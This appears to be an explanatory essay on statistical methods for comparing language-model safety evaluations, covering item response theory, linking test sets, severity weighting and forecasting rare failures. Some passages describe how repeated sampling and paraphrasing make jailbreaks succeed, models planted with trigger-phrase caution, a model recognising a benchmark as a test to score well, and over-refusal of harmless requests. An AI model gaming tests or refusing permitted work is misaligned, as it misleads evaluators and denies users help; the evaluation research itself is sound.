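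The researchers checked how reliable the discrimination estimates were by splitting the models into two halves at random and fitting each half separately. The 25 prompts with the highest discrimination in one half kept only 28% of it in the other half on the AdvBench benchmark and 38% on HarmBench, because many of them had scored high by chance. When the researchers regularised the fit, adding assumptions that make extreme values unlikely, the figures rose to 68% and 76%.

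### Different prompts on one scale

Suppose that model A has a score of 2 and answers only hard prompts, with a difficulty of 1. Model B has a score of 1 and answers only easy prompts, with a difficulty of −2. If every discrimination is 1, A fails on 26.9% of its prompts and B on 4.7%. A looks far worse on these raw rates, but an analyst who knows the difficulties can recover both scores, even though the models had no prompt in common, by adding the difficulty to each model's log-odds of a safe response. A's log-odds are 1, so its score is $1+1=2$. B's are 3, so its score is $3-2=1$.

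In an adaptive test, a program picks each new prompt based on the model's responses so far. It chooses the one expected to give the most information about the model's score, which is the prompt with the highest value of $a_j^2P_j(1-P_j)$, so each model answers a different list of prompts. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, June 2026), a study of six benchmarks, tested this method on models that weren't used in the calibration. On AIR-Bench 2024, six of the 5,694 prompts were enough to rank the models with a correlation of 0.91 to the ranking from the full benchmark. The method did badly on SafetyBench, where its correlation was still below 0.90 after 3,000 prompts, while randomly chosen prompts reached 0.90 with about 556.

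These short lists are comparable because other models had already answered every prompt in the benchmark, which put the prompts on one difficulty scale. Two companies' separate test sets lack a shared scale because no group of models has answered both.

### Two test sets with nothing in common

Now suppose that the analyst has only A's responses to A's prompts and B's responses to B's prompts. The formula contains only the difference $\theta_m-b_j$. Adding the same constant to A's score and to the difficulty of every prompt A received leaves each of those differences unchanged, so the data are exactly as likely as before. Taking 2 away gives a second account of the same results:

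| | First account | Second account |
|---|---|---|
| A's score | 2 | 0 |
| Difficulty of A's prompts | 1 | −1 |
| B's score | 1 | 1 |
| Difficulty of B's prompts | −2 | −2 |
| A's failure rate on A's prompts | 26.9% | 26.9% |
| B's failure rate on B's prompts | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| A's failure rate on B's prompts | 1.8% | 11.9% |

A is the safer model in one account and the less safe model in the other. Collecting a million more responses of the same kind would not show which account is right, because the accounts differ only in how A would behave on prompts it never received.

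Having many models on each side doesn't solve the problem either if no model or prompt appears on both. On one side, the analyst can replace $\theta$ with $k\theta+c$, $b$ with $kb+c$ and $a$ with $a/k$, for any positive $k$, without changing $a(\theta-b)$. The two sides' scales can therefore differ in the size of their units as well as their zero points.

A third model, C, that answered both sets of prompts can be used to compare A and B. Suppose that C fails on 73.1% of A's prompts and 11.9% of B's. In log-odds, A's prompts are 3 units harder for C than B's prompts are. A does 2 units better than C on A's prompts, and B does 1 unit better than C on B's prompts. A is therefore 1 unit safer than B, and the first account is right.

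This calculation assumes that the difference in difficulty between A's prompts and B's is the same for C as for other models. If C's developer had trained it against attacks like those in A's set, C might fail on only 26.9% of A's prompts, the same rate as A. The calculation would then put A 1 unit below B. Using several linking models with different training histories makes such an error less likely.

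Prompts that both models answered also link the two sets, but only if the models sometimes fail on them. Fifty blunt requests that almost every model refuses would provide hardly any link. If each model responds once to each of 50 shared prompts and fails on about half, the standard error of the gap between their scores is about 0.4 units. If each fails on about 5%, the standard error is about 0.9 units, nearly as large as the true gap in the example.

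In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) had to choose linking prompts, called anchors, for a test in ten languages. They gave every language a general difficulty, and every prompt an extra difficulty in each language except English. Their statistical model has the same ambiguity, because adding a constant to the general difficulty of Swahili and subtracting it from every prompt's extra difficulty in Swahili changes none of the predictions.

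The researchers looked for prompts that behave alike in every language. They kept those with safe-response rates between 5% and 95%, measured how far each prompt's fitted curve moved between English and the other languages, and chose the 40 most stable of the 315. In their fit, they then assumed that the extra difficulty of these 40 was close to zero. They call the procedure a heuristic. It would fail if translation into Swahili had made nearly all the prompts harder in their own right, because the curves of even the most stable ones would have moved, and the fit would attribute that movement to the language.

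### Difficulty as a random draw

Software will often return scores even when nothing links the test sets, because the analyst has specified that all the prompts' difficulties come from one distribution. If that distribution is a standard normal in the example of A and B, A's failure rate of 26.9% implies a score of about 1.2, and B's rate of 4.7% implies a score of about 3.4. B then seems 2.2 units safer, although A is actually 1 unit safer. Using one distribution for both sets of prompts assumes that they are equally hard on average, so the scores are just the raw failure rates on another scale.

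The opposite choice is to leave the difficulties free and treat the models as draws from one distribution. Two unconnected groups of models then each get an average score near zero, whatever their failure rates, because the analyst has assumed the groups are equally safe on average.

Statisticians call terms of this kind random effects, and a model that combines them with ordinary fixed terms is a mixed-effects model. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, uses one for comparing several AI models that answered the same questions:

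$$s_{im}=\mu+\alpha_m+\delta_i+\gamma_{im}.$$

The score of model $m$ on question $i$ is the sum of an overall average, a fixed effect for the model, a random effect for the question, and noise. The random effect doesn't bias the comparison between models here, because they were all tested on the same questions, so none got a harder mix.

He fitted the mixed-effects model to the results of six small open models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test covering 14 subjects. When he included a random effect for each subject but none for each question, the standard error of the gap between two models was 1.57 percentage points, about what one would expect if the models had answered different questions. Adding the question effect reduced it to 1.30, close to the result of a paired test. Of the 15 pairs of models, five differed significantly in simple paired tests, three after a correction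 for making 15 comparisons, and two in the mixed-effects model.

The same problem arises when the lists only partly overlap. Suppose that models A and B share 100 prompts and that each also has 900 of its own. If difficulty varies between prompts as much as the leftover noise does, a mixed-effects model that estimates the gap between A and B gives the shared prompts only 18% of the weight. The other 82% goes to the comparison of A's own prompts with B's own. If any model's failure rate would be 10 points higher on A's own prompts than on B's own, the estimated gap is wrong by 8.2 points, even though 100 shared prompts were available to correct it.

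The analyst can prevent this by giving each company's own prompts a separate average difficulty. The software then estimates the gap from the shared prompts alone, so the estimate is less precise. If there are no shared prompts, the software can't estimate the gap, which is the correct outcome.

### Hierarchical models in AI testing

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, has built software for fitting statistical models with several layers of random effects. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes tests in which responses belong to prompts, prompts to topics and topics to broader domains. The software estimates all the layers at once. Its main benefit is partial pooling, which pulls the estimate for a small category towards the average of the other categories.

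Suppose, for example, that failure rates average 5% across categories, and that this average is given the same weight as results from 40 prompts. A category with no failures in 10 prompts then gets an estimate of $2/50=4\%$ instead of zero, while one with no failures in 400 prompts gets $2/440\approx0.5\%$. This adjustment is sensible when the categories are similar, but it could understate the failure rate in a small category where a model is exceptionally weak.

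Luettgau and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. A plain average over all the responses gives reasoning 84% of the weight. Their overall estimate falls midway between the two domains, where they say one would intuitively expect it. But using the midpoint is also a choice of reference mix, with coding and reasoning each counting for half. A company whose customers mostly write code would want an average that gives coding more than half the weight.

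They also propose treating two models as equivalent when one model's uncertainty interval lies entirely inside the other's. This rule seems risky for safety tests, because a model tested on a dozen prompts has an interval so wide that it could contain the interval of a much safer model.

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* later tested the institute's method more broadly. It compared hierarchical models with ordinary margins of error and with two kinds of bootstrap, which estimate uncertainty by resampling the results. The methods that ignored the grouping of prompts gave biased estimates that could make equal models look different. Resampling whole groups was also unreliable when data were scarce. Its estimates of the effect of extra reasoning were four times as sensitive to the amount of data as the hierarchical model's.

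Grouping matters particularly for jailbreaks, since testers often produce hundreds from a few templates. If 1,000 prompts come from 20 templates and the results within a template have a correlation of 0.1, they give only about as much information as 170 independent prompts. Often nobody has recorded the templates. Llewellyn and Gray, in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, infer the groups from numerical representations of the prompts' meaning and use those groups in a hierarchical model. On tests of resistance to attack, this lowered the average error of the performance estimates by 4% to 73%. All these refinements improve the margins of error, but none can link two companies' test sets if no link already exists.

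### One safety score or several

A single $\theta$ makes sense only if models that are safer on one kind of prompt tend to be safer on the others. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues checked this in August 2026. They scored each model separately on each of the eight benchmarks, which cover harmful requests, truthfulness and over-refusal (refusing harmless requests that look harmful). They then used factor analysis on the 134 models with complete results to look for a few underlying scores that could explain the correlations among the eight benchmark scores.

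One factor explained 47% of the variance between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The researchers called the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. They regard at least two factors as firmly established and the third as less certain, because their criteria gave conflicting results about it.

The clearest pattern was that models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both reward refusing harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89 with each other and about −0.7 with scores on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless ones. Averaging the benchmarks hides this trade-off. Five of the eight reward refusing harmful requests and one rewards answering harmless ones, so a model that refused everything would average 83% on those six. Truthfulness was almost unrelated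 to how strictly models refused.

In contrast, Zhang, Patel and colleagues conclude from their multilingual test that models refuse different kinds of harm mainly through a shared mechanism, because the strongest factor in their data was 7.4 times as strong as the next. Both findings can be right, because their prompts were all harmful requests and so mostly fell under what the August study calls refusal strictness. But on a second set of harmful prompts, the ratio was only 3.3, just above their cut-off of 3. Their evidence also comes from only 16 models, which were run with various sampling settings to produce the 61 test-takers.

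These results limit what linking can do. If A's test set consists of harmful requests and B's also includes many harmless ones, even good anchors among the harmful requests can't put both models' overall results on one scale, because B's results partly measure how it handles harmless requests.

### Scores above 95%

Item response theory can separate models whose safety rates are nearly the same. On the 1,000-prompt Anthropic Red Team benchmark, Spagliardi and colleagues found that 67 of 77 models responded safely more than 95% of the time, but these models' latent scores ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Models with safety rates of 95.7% and 99.9% could differ by nearly five units on the latent scale, and the researchers present this as extra resolution among the safest models.

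Those rates correspond to 43 failures for one model and one for the other. A gap that large is not due to luck, so the order of the two models is well supported, but that order was already clear from the failure rates. Across all six benchmarks, the rankings by latent score and by failure rate had a correlation of at least 0.97.

The distance between the models' scores depends on which curve is assumed. A prompt is most informative when its difficulty is close to the model's score, and a benchmark that most models pass almost perfectly probably has very few prompts with a difficulty near 6. The top score therefore depends on the shape of the curve far beyond the difficulty of most prompts. If all prompts were equally difficult, failure rates of 43 and 1 per thousand would be 2.1 standard deviations apart with the logistic curve, but 1.4 apart with the normal curve, which many statisticians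 would consider just as reasonable. The data barely help in choosing between the curves, because the difference lies in the rarest failures.

The top scores also conflict with the study's own assumptions. It starts from the assumption that scores follow a standard normal distribution, in which a value above 6 should occur about once in a billion draws. This assumption pulls every score towards zero, so the condition for the best estimate becomes

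$$\sum_j a_j\left[x_{mj}-P_j(\theta)\right]=\theta.$$

If every discrimination were 1, a model with a score of 6 would have six fewer failures than the fitted curve predicts. If such a model failed one of 1,000 prompts, the curve would predict seven failures. Without the pull towards zero, its score would be even higher, and a model with no failures would have an infinite score.

The single failure behind a 99.9% safety rate could also be a safe response that the grader marked as unsafe. Spagliardi and colleagues checked that their formula reproduced how often the models responded safely to each prompt, but they used the same responses they had fitted it to, and they say this doesn't test the formula on new data.

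The spread from 1.19 to 6.06 reflects a real difference in failures, but an assumption about prompts that hardly anyone sent widens it. It is still unknown whether the top model is also much safer under stronger attacks, and finding out requires sending both models harder prompts.

### Prompts that are harder for one model than its score predicts

The formula assumes that each prompt has the same difficulty for every model. Zhang, Cai and Chen object to this and prefer to estimate each prompt's failure probability for a single model from repeated responses. This avoids the assumption, but it gives only the combined quantity $a_j(\theta_m-b_j)$, so we can't tell whether a low failure probability comes from a safe model or an easy prompt.

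The August study shows how much is lost by assigning each prompt one difficulty for all models. A 40-prompt test of latent scores did not distinguish 41 pairs of models on any of the eight benchmarks, yet the models in these pairs gave different results on a median of 1,052 prompts, about a fifth of the total. Some of this difference is noise, since the same model, tested twice, changed its result on about 3% of the prompts in one benchmark with a stable grader and on about 25% in another with a more sensitive one. The rest comes from prompts that are harder for one model in the pair than for the other. Many of the pairs were successive versions or different sizes of one company's model, so even closely related models fail on different prompts.

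The researchers collected one response per prompt at a temperature of zero, which removes most of the randomness in a model's responses. A failure probability of 30% in their fit therefore mostly means that about three in ten models with that score fail on the prompt, not that a single model fails on three attempts in ten.

Language is one source of these differences. In the multilingual test, 22 of the 61 configurations had their highest failure rates in English. xAI's Grok models failed on 22.0% of prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali, while GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese. Zhang, Patel and colleagues checked whether Grok's safe responses in other languages came only from misunderstanding the request, and found that accounting for this changed its failure rates by less than one percentage point. Their formula includes a term for each combination of model and language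 to account for these differences. Such terms help only with recorded features, and estimating one requires results from that model in that language.

Sometimes the prompt itself is flawed. Severe mistranslations caused some of the largest outliers in the multilingual test, although overall translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in prompts' extra difficulty. Zhang, Cai and Chen looked at 18 mathematics questions that one model consistently answered "wrongly" in the same way, and judged eight of them mislabelled or ambiguous. Likewise, if a jailbreak looks unusually hard for a single model, it may be worth reading the prompt before adjusting for its difficulty.

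Unexpected failures can also reveal that a model is behaving differently on part of a test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instructed models to be as cautious as possible, either on one category of harm or only when a trigger phrase appeared. They then looked for models that failed on easy prompts while passing harder ones. This method caught 90% of the models that were cautious on one category and 97% of those given a trigger phrase, but it also flagged 10% of ordinary models. When the models were cautious on every prompt, it caught only 35%, because a uniformly cautious model looks like a safer one. A model that recognises a whole benchmark as a test could therefore get a high latent score without being flagged.

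### From a latent score back to a failure rate

An operator wants to know how many unsafe responses to expect, and a score of 2 doesn't answer that. Converting it means averaging the failure probabilities over a prompt mix $D$:

$$R_m(D)=\sum_j D(j)\,\sigma\bigl(a_j(b_j-\theta_m)\bigr).$$

For A with a score of 2 and B with a score of 1, and with the easy and hard prompts from before, the results are:

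| Share of hard prompts | A | B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 4.7% | −2.9 points |
| 10% | 4.3% | 9.3% | −5.0 points |
| 50% | 14.3% | 27.4% | −13.0 points |
| All | 26.9% | 50.0% | −23.1 points |

The gap of one unit never changes, but the number of failures that A would prevent varies eightfold. (As with any gap in log-odds, the average effect depends on the starting probabilities.)

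A is ahead in every row because the method gives each model a single score and uses only positive discriminations. The model with the higher score is therefore safer on every prompt, and no mix of prompts can reverse the order. This consistent order is an assumption of the method, not a finding, and it fails when one model does badly in one language and another model does badly in a different one.

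The calculation also needs the difficulty of each prompt in the operator's traffic, which no benchmark provides. The operator could estimate it by sending a sample of that traffic to several models with known scores. But an operator who can do that can usually also send the sample to A and B and count their failures directly.

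## Whether an average over prompts measures a model's safety

An operator who counts failures in a sample of traffic and a researcher who converts a latent score into a failure rate are both measuring an average over prompts. The conclusion that the model with the lower average failure rate is safer depends on premises, several of which are doubtful.

### The argument for the average

Unsafe responses matter because they do harm. Nobody knows beforehand which responses will be unsafe, so a sensible operator tries to keep the expected harm low. If a service will receive $N$ prompts from a mix $D$, and every unsafe response does the same amount of harm $h$, the expected harm from model $m$ is

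$$H_m=hN\sum_x D(x)\,p_m(x)=hN\,R_m(D).$$

Since $h$ and $N$ are the same for every model, the model with the lowest failure rate on $D$ causes the least expected harm. Replacing B with A changes expected harm by $hN$ times the average partial effect, which is the average change in failure probability across the prompts when only the model changes. On a service with a million prompts a day, lowering the failure rate from 0.3% to 0.2% prevents 1,000 unsafe responses a day.

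Engineers have long reasoned this way. The planners of the Delta Works, the Dutch flood defences, defined risk in 1953 as the probability of an event multiplied by its magnitude, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted the same definition in 1975.

The argument assumes that some mix of prompts can be justified as the right one to average over, and that all failures are equally harmful. It also assumes that only the mean of the failure probabilities matters, and that the result describes the model rather than how people use it.

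### Choosing the reference mix

Model B from the earlier examples fails on 2% of ordinary prompts and 30% of adversarial ones. Suppose another model, C, fails on 0.5% of ordinary prompts and 40% of adversarial ones.

| Adversarial share | C's failure rate | B's failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | 2.3% |
| 5% | 2.5% | 3.4% |
| 13% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| 30% | 12.4% | 10.4% |
| 50% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

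C is safer on average only when adversarial prompts make up less than about 13% of the mix. In general, if one model is better by $g$ points on ordinary prompts and worse by $k$ points on adversarial ones, the two tie when the adversarial share is $g/(g+k)$, which here is $1.5/(1.5+10)$. The ranking of these models therefore depends on the mix of prompts.

Current traffic is a good candidate for the reference because it consists of prompts people really send. Chouldechova and colleagues make this point about comparisons between categories of harm. If a model fails more often on requests about crime than on requests for adult content, and both sets come from real use, the difference describes what happens in use. If a developer wrote the two lists by rules of thumb, one list may simply have been much harder than the other. The same objection applies to an overall rate that averages such lists.

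But current traffic reflects only one service at one time. A model awaiting release has no traffic yet, and the prompts people send to its predecessor can become out of date within months, as the shifts in ChatGPT's traffic showed. People find uses for a new model's new abilities, and attackers adapt to it. For a decision about the future, the better reference is therefore a forecast of the mix of prompts the model will receive.

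The argument for the average can still hold when that forecast is uncertain. Suppose an operator thinks there is an 80% chance that 5% of next year's prompts will be adversarial and a 20% chance that half of them will be. If the total number of prompts is the same in both cases, the expected adversarial share is $0.8\times5\%+0.2\times50\%=14\%$. B then has a lower expected failure rate than C, 5.9% against 6.0%, even though C would be safer in the more likely case. Averaging the possible mixes gives a single mix, so the operator still needs only one number per model, but it is difficult to justify the 80% and 20% probabilities.

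Some future prompts will also be of kinds that no test has included. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) respond to a similar objection, that a nuclear safety study omits the accidents its analysts didn't think of. They suggest adding a category for everything missing from the list and estimating its probability from whatever evidence exists. If untested kinds of prompts make up 0.5% of next year's traffic, they could add up to half a percentage point to a model's failure rate. The failure rates of Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on shared prompts differed by a tenth of that, or 0.05 percentage points.

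Kaplan and Garrick answer the critic by arguing that every alternative to building reactors also has unlisted dangers, so an incomplete list is no reason to prefer one option over another. The same argument applies to two models with similar abilities. It is weaker when one model can do things that the other can't, because the more capable model will probably receive more prompts that nobody anticipated.

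Testers can avoid relying on a single forecast by publishing results for several mixes of prompts, along with the failure rate on each kind of prompt. Readers can then weight those rates by the mix they expect. A parent choosing a homework helper and a bank offering a chatbot to the public may both be right to reach opposite conclusions about B and C. However, there may be no overall winner, and with many kinds of prompt there are many possible mixes, so a publisher can pick a flattering few. Showing several mixes seems the best practice for published comparisons, but an operator choosing one model still needs the mix expected on its own service.

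### Weighting failures by severity

A rude remark and working instructions for a weapon both count as one failure in an ordinary failure rate. If harm differs between failures, the expected harm becomes

$$H_m=N\sum_x D(x)\,p_m(x)\,h_m(x),$$

where $h_m(x)$ is the average harm done by model $m$'s unsafe responses to prompt $x$. It depends on the model because two unsafe responses to the same prompt can differ greatly in how much they help.

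In *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026) propose a calculation of this kind for companies that use language models. They run the same task many times, group responses with the same meaning, multiply each group's share of the responses by its cost, and add the results to get the expected loss. They recommend the calculation only when someone can assign meaningful costs, which is easier for a bank's lending decisions than for insults and weapons.

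The weight given to severe failures can decide which model counts as safer. Suppose model A gives minor unsafe responses to 1% of prompts and never a severe one, while model B gives minor ones to 0.18% and severe ones to 0.02%. B's failure rate is a fifth of A's. If one severe failure does as much harm as $w$ minor ones, then A's expected harm per hundred prompts, measured in minor failures, is 1 and B's is $0.18+0.02w$. A therefore has the lower expected harm if a severe failure is more than 41 times as bad as a minor one.

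Kaplan and Garrick would object to reducing the comparison to one number. Multiplying probability by consequence treats a rare disaster as equivalent to a frequent nuisance, which they say are clearly different. They define risk as a curve showing the probability of damage at or above each level. They also allow separate scales for different kinds of damage, such as deaths and lost property, which turns the curve into a surface.

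The curve is more informative, but it doesn't always show which model is better. When one model's curve lies below the other's at every level of damage, that model is better whatever the weights. In the example, the curves cross because B is less likely to do any damage and A is less likely to do severe damage. The operator must still decide how much more a severe failure matters than a minor one. Publishing the counts at each level of severity lets readers make that decision themselves, just as publishing rates for each kind of prompt lets them choose a mix.

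The right weight also depends on what people could do without the model. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, recommend assessing marginal risk, the risk that a model adds beyond that of existing models and other technologies. By this standard, instructions that anyone can find on the first page of a web search deserve a low weight, even if a grader labels them unsafe. With other researchers, they found that the marginal risk of openly released models was low for automated discovery of software flaws and substantial for sexual images made without consent. Those findings concern the models of early 2024, and the one on software flaws in particular needs reassessing for current models.

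Weighting severe failures heavily makes the average hard to estimate. Let $w=1{,}000$ in the example and suppose testers send B 10,000 prompts. They should expect 18 minor failures and 2 severe ones, for a weighted total of 2,018, nearly all from the severe failures. The standard error of that total is about 1,400. The test also has a 14% chance of containing no severe failure, and the estimate would then be around 18, less than a hundredth of the expected total. Garcia-Lorite and Merino acknowledge that rare events may not appear in a finite number of runs.

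### Two models with the same mean

Even when every failure does the same harm, models with the same failure rate can carry different risks. Suppose one model has a 1% failure probability on every prompt. Another always fails on 1% of prompts and never on the rest. If people try each prompt repeatedly, the share of prompts that draw at least one unsafe response soon differs:

| Attempts per prompt | Model that fails 1% of the time on every prompt | Model that always fails on 1% of prompts |
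|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 1% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 1% |

For a prompt with failure probability $p$, the chance of at least one failure in $K$ independent attempts is $1-(1-p)^K$. The share of prompts that fail at least once is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\left[1-(1-p)^K\right].$$

For a given mean, this share is largest when all prompts have the same failure probability and smallest when each prompt either always fails or never does. The two models in the table are these extremes. From a 1% failure rate alone, a reader can conclude only that at least one of 100 attempts will succeed on between 1% and 63% of prompts.

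Two models can both give unsafe responses 1% of the time, one at the same rate on every prompt and the other on only a few prompts. Whether this difference matters depends on how the harm occurs. Over 1,000 prompts with 100 attempts at each, both models are expected to give 1,000 unsafe responses. If each response does separate harm, as with insults to different users, the models are equally bad. If a person needs to obtain an answer only once, repeats of it add little harm, and the model with the 1% rate on every prompt is much worse because it gives unsafe answers to more of the prompts.

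Anyone who discovers one of the other model's bad prompts can rely on it and share it. That prompt would then make up more of the traffic, and the failure rate would rise. But the developer can also find the prompt easily and fix the fault.

The mean is more useful when each person brings a new prompt. If $n$ prompts are drawn independently from the mix and each gets one response, the chance of at least one unsafe response is exactly $1-(1-R)^n$, however much the failure rate varies between prompts. At a mean failure rate of one in a million, a service that receives a million prompts a day has a 63% chance of at least one failure each day. Someone who regards even a single failure as a disaster therefore needs only the mean in this case, but the estimate has to be accurate for a very small rate.

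#### Experiments with repeated attempts

An earlier study pooled responses from 49 sampling settings, counted a request as a failure if the best-scoring response was unsafe, and concluded that some settings made the models more vulnerable. To check that study, Chouldechova and colleagues compared a single attempt with 49 attempts at the same setting.

More random sampling mostly left the single-attempt failure rate near 20%, but it raised the share of requests with at least one unsafe response in 49 attempts. With a mean failure rate of 20%, that share can be anywhere from 20% to practically 100%, depending on how the failures are spread across requests. The more random settings raised it by giving more requests a small chance of failure. A request with a 2% chance of failure per attempt has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 49 attempts. The researchers conclude that repetition combined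 with randomness, rather than the settings themselves, explains the high success rates in the earlier study.

They also repeated 160 supposedly harmful requests 50 times each on an older Llama model, without any jailbreak, and 83% of the requests drew at least one response that the grader flagged. Another team had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on the same model and requests, and below 60% for many of the others. The two teams used different graders, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. The researchers' own review also found that many of the requests were fairly innocent, so the 83% exaggerates the danger. Still, the result suggests that some jailbreaks get much of their apparent power from the number of attempts.

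In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked five open models 313 harmful questions from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without jailbreaks. For each question, they first collected one response with greedy decoding, then 10,000 randomly sampled responses.

| Model | Questions with a harmful response: one greedy response | Questions with a harmful response: 10,000 random responses |
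|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B look the same in the greedy test. At smaller sample sizes of random responses, Llama gave harmful answers to fewer questions than Qwen, but the order reversed after 1,000 responses per question. The other models kept their ranks, so repeated sampling changed the gaps between models more than their ranking.

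Counting a question as failed if at least one of 10,000 responses is flagged makes the result extremely sensitive to grader errors. If the grader wrongly flagged one safe response in 10,000 on average, a perfectly safe model would appear to fail on 63% of the questions. Angell and colleagues list fallible graders as a limitation. The Olmo result is some evidence that false alarms alone don't explain Llama 3.1 8B's 74%. If all of Olmo's flagged responses were false alarms, an error rate of about two in 100,000 would account for its 17.9%, and the same rate would produce only 17.9% for Llama. False alarms could explain the rest only if they were much more common on Llama's responses or concentrated differently across the questions.

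The yes-or-no label also hides a choice about how severe a response must be to count as harmful. The grader gives each response one of five scores from 0 to 1, and Angell and colleagues count 0.75 and above as harmful. A score of 0.5 is therefore treated the same as 0, and 0.75 the same as 1.

People are more likely to rephrase a question than to send it unchanged 10,000 times, and rephrasing can matter more. Angell and colleagues had another AI model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 questions, without trying to defeat the models' training. Paraphrasing often changed the failure probability by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading xenophobia, Llama 3.1 8B's estimated failure probability was about one in eight million with the original wording and 28% with the worst of the 25 paraphrases. Picking the highest of 25 estimates tends to select one that is too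 high by chance, but direct sampling confirmed that the paraphrases with high estimates drew harmful responses sooner.

This also weakens the case for using a list of topics as a reference mix. Two test sets could contain the same 309 questions and give very different failure rates because the wording differs.

### Forecasting the worst prompt

A test of a few thousand prompts can miss the prompts that matter most after release. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 makes the model fail half the time and the rest are safe. The average failure rate is one in 20,000, but a test of 1,000 random prompts has a 90% chance of containing no dangerous prompts.

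In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such failures from the pattern among the riskiest prompts in the test. They forecast three quantities. The worst-query risk is the highest failure probability among $n$ prompts. The behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose failure probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when each of the $n$ prompts gets one response. It can be high even when no single prompt has a high failure probability.

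The method needs each test prompt's failure probability $p$, because a list of safe responses would give no clue to how close each prompt came to failing. The researchers convert each probability into a score,

$$\psi=-\log(-\log p),$$

which rises as $p$ rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with maxima, suggests that for high scores the logarithm of the share of prompts above $\psi$ should fall roughly along a straight line:

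$$\log S(\psi)\approx a\psi+b,$$

where $S(\psi)$ is that share and $a$ is negative. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test. The score that one prompt in $n$ should exceed is the point where $S=1/n$, which is $-(\log n+b)/a$.

For example, suppose one test prompt in a hundred has a failure probability of at least $10^{-6}$ and one in a thousand has at least $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. On a straight line, it shrinks by a third again with each further factor of ten, to 2.7 for one prompt in 10,000 and 1.8 for one in 100,000. The forecast for the worst of 100,000 prompts is therefore a failure probability of about 1.7%, although the riskiest prompts in the test failed only about once in ten thousand attempts.

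Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on generated requests for dangerous information, using tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other forecasts must have missed by much more. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the worst prompt 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line-based forecasts. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates. In most of these experiments, the researchers measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, because estimating the chance of any harmful answer would have taken far more sampling.

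Angell and colleagues estimated the probability of any harmful response instead, and used the results for 30% of their paraphrases to predict the worst of the remaining 70%. The predictions were close, but the researchers split the paraphrases at random, so nearly every question probably had versions in both groups. The result therefore doesn't show that the method works for questions on new subjects.

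#### When the test lacks a kind of prompt

In their experiments, Jones and colleagues drew the prompts in the test and in use from the same source, and they say they did not study what happens when the two differ. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, explain why even using the same source may not be enough. If one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to fail, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none of them, so a line fitted to the test results will describe only the other prompts. Ten billion prompts in use will contain about a hundred of the prompts that make the model likely to fail.

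They tried the forecast on WildChat prompts marked as toxic, scoring each by the probability that the model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the highest score for all eleven models tested. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude.

This seems to conflict with the earlier result, in which only a third of forecasts were too low. The prompts probably explain much of the difference. Jones and colleagues generated each set from a single instruction, so its prompts were similar. Real conversations include unusual kinds of prompts that a small sample misses. Schwarzer and Niekum also show that random error in the usual way of fitting the line tends to make forecasts too high, so a forecast can be too high on uniform prompts but far too low on varied ones.

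The paper's remedy is to train the model so that its worst failures become easier to forecast. This reduced the squared error on new tasks by factors of 14 to 60. The results are promising, but they come from two artificial settings, a game about keeping a password secret and a small grid with traps.

#### Averaging only the worst responses

A compromise between the mean and the single worst case is to average only the worst responses, such as the most toxic tenth. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) describes 2024 work by Nitsure and colleagues, who ranked models partly by such averages and got a different order from the usual one.

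Zhou asked whether the shape of the tail, meaning how quickly extreme scores become rarer, could distinguish models with the same mean score and the same average over the worst tenth of scores. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to change the shape index by 0.28, a large effect, but with 30,000 prompts the change was 0.009. Zhou calculated that detecting a difference of 0.10 with reasonable reliability takes at least 31,400 prompts per model. No comparison between four open models passed all the checks Zhou had fixed in advance. Most safety tests use far fewer prompts, so claims about the shape of a model's tail deserve suspicion even when the tail is what matters.

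### How far the result belongs to the model

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that testing a model alone usually cannot establish whether it is safe. Their main example is phishing, in which criminals send emails to trick people into revealing passwords or opening malicious files. The email may be an ordinary message about a deadline. The danger is in the linked page or the attachment, which the model never receives. A grader would have no reason to label the email unsafe, so the failure rate would not include the harm. A model trained to refuse these requests would also refuse to write ordinary emails.

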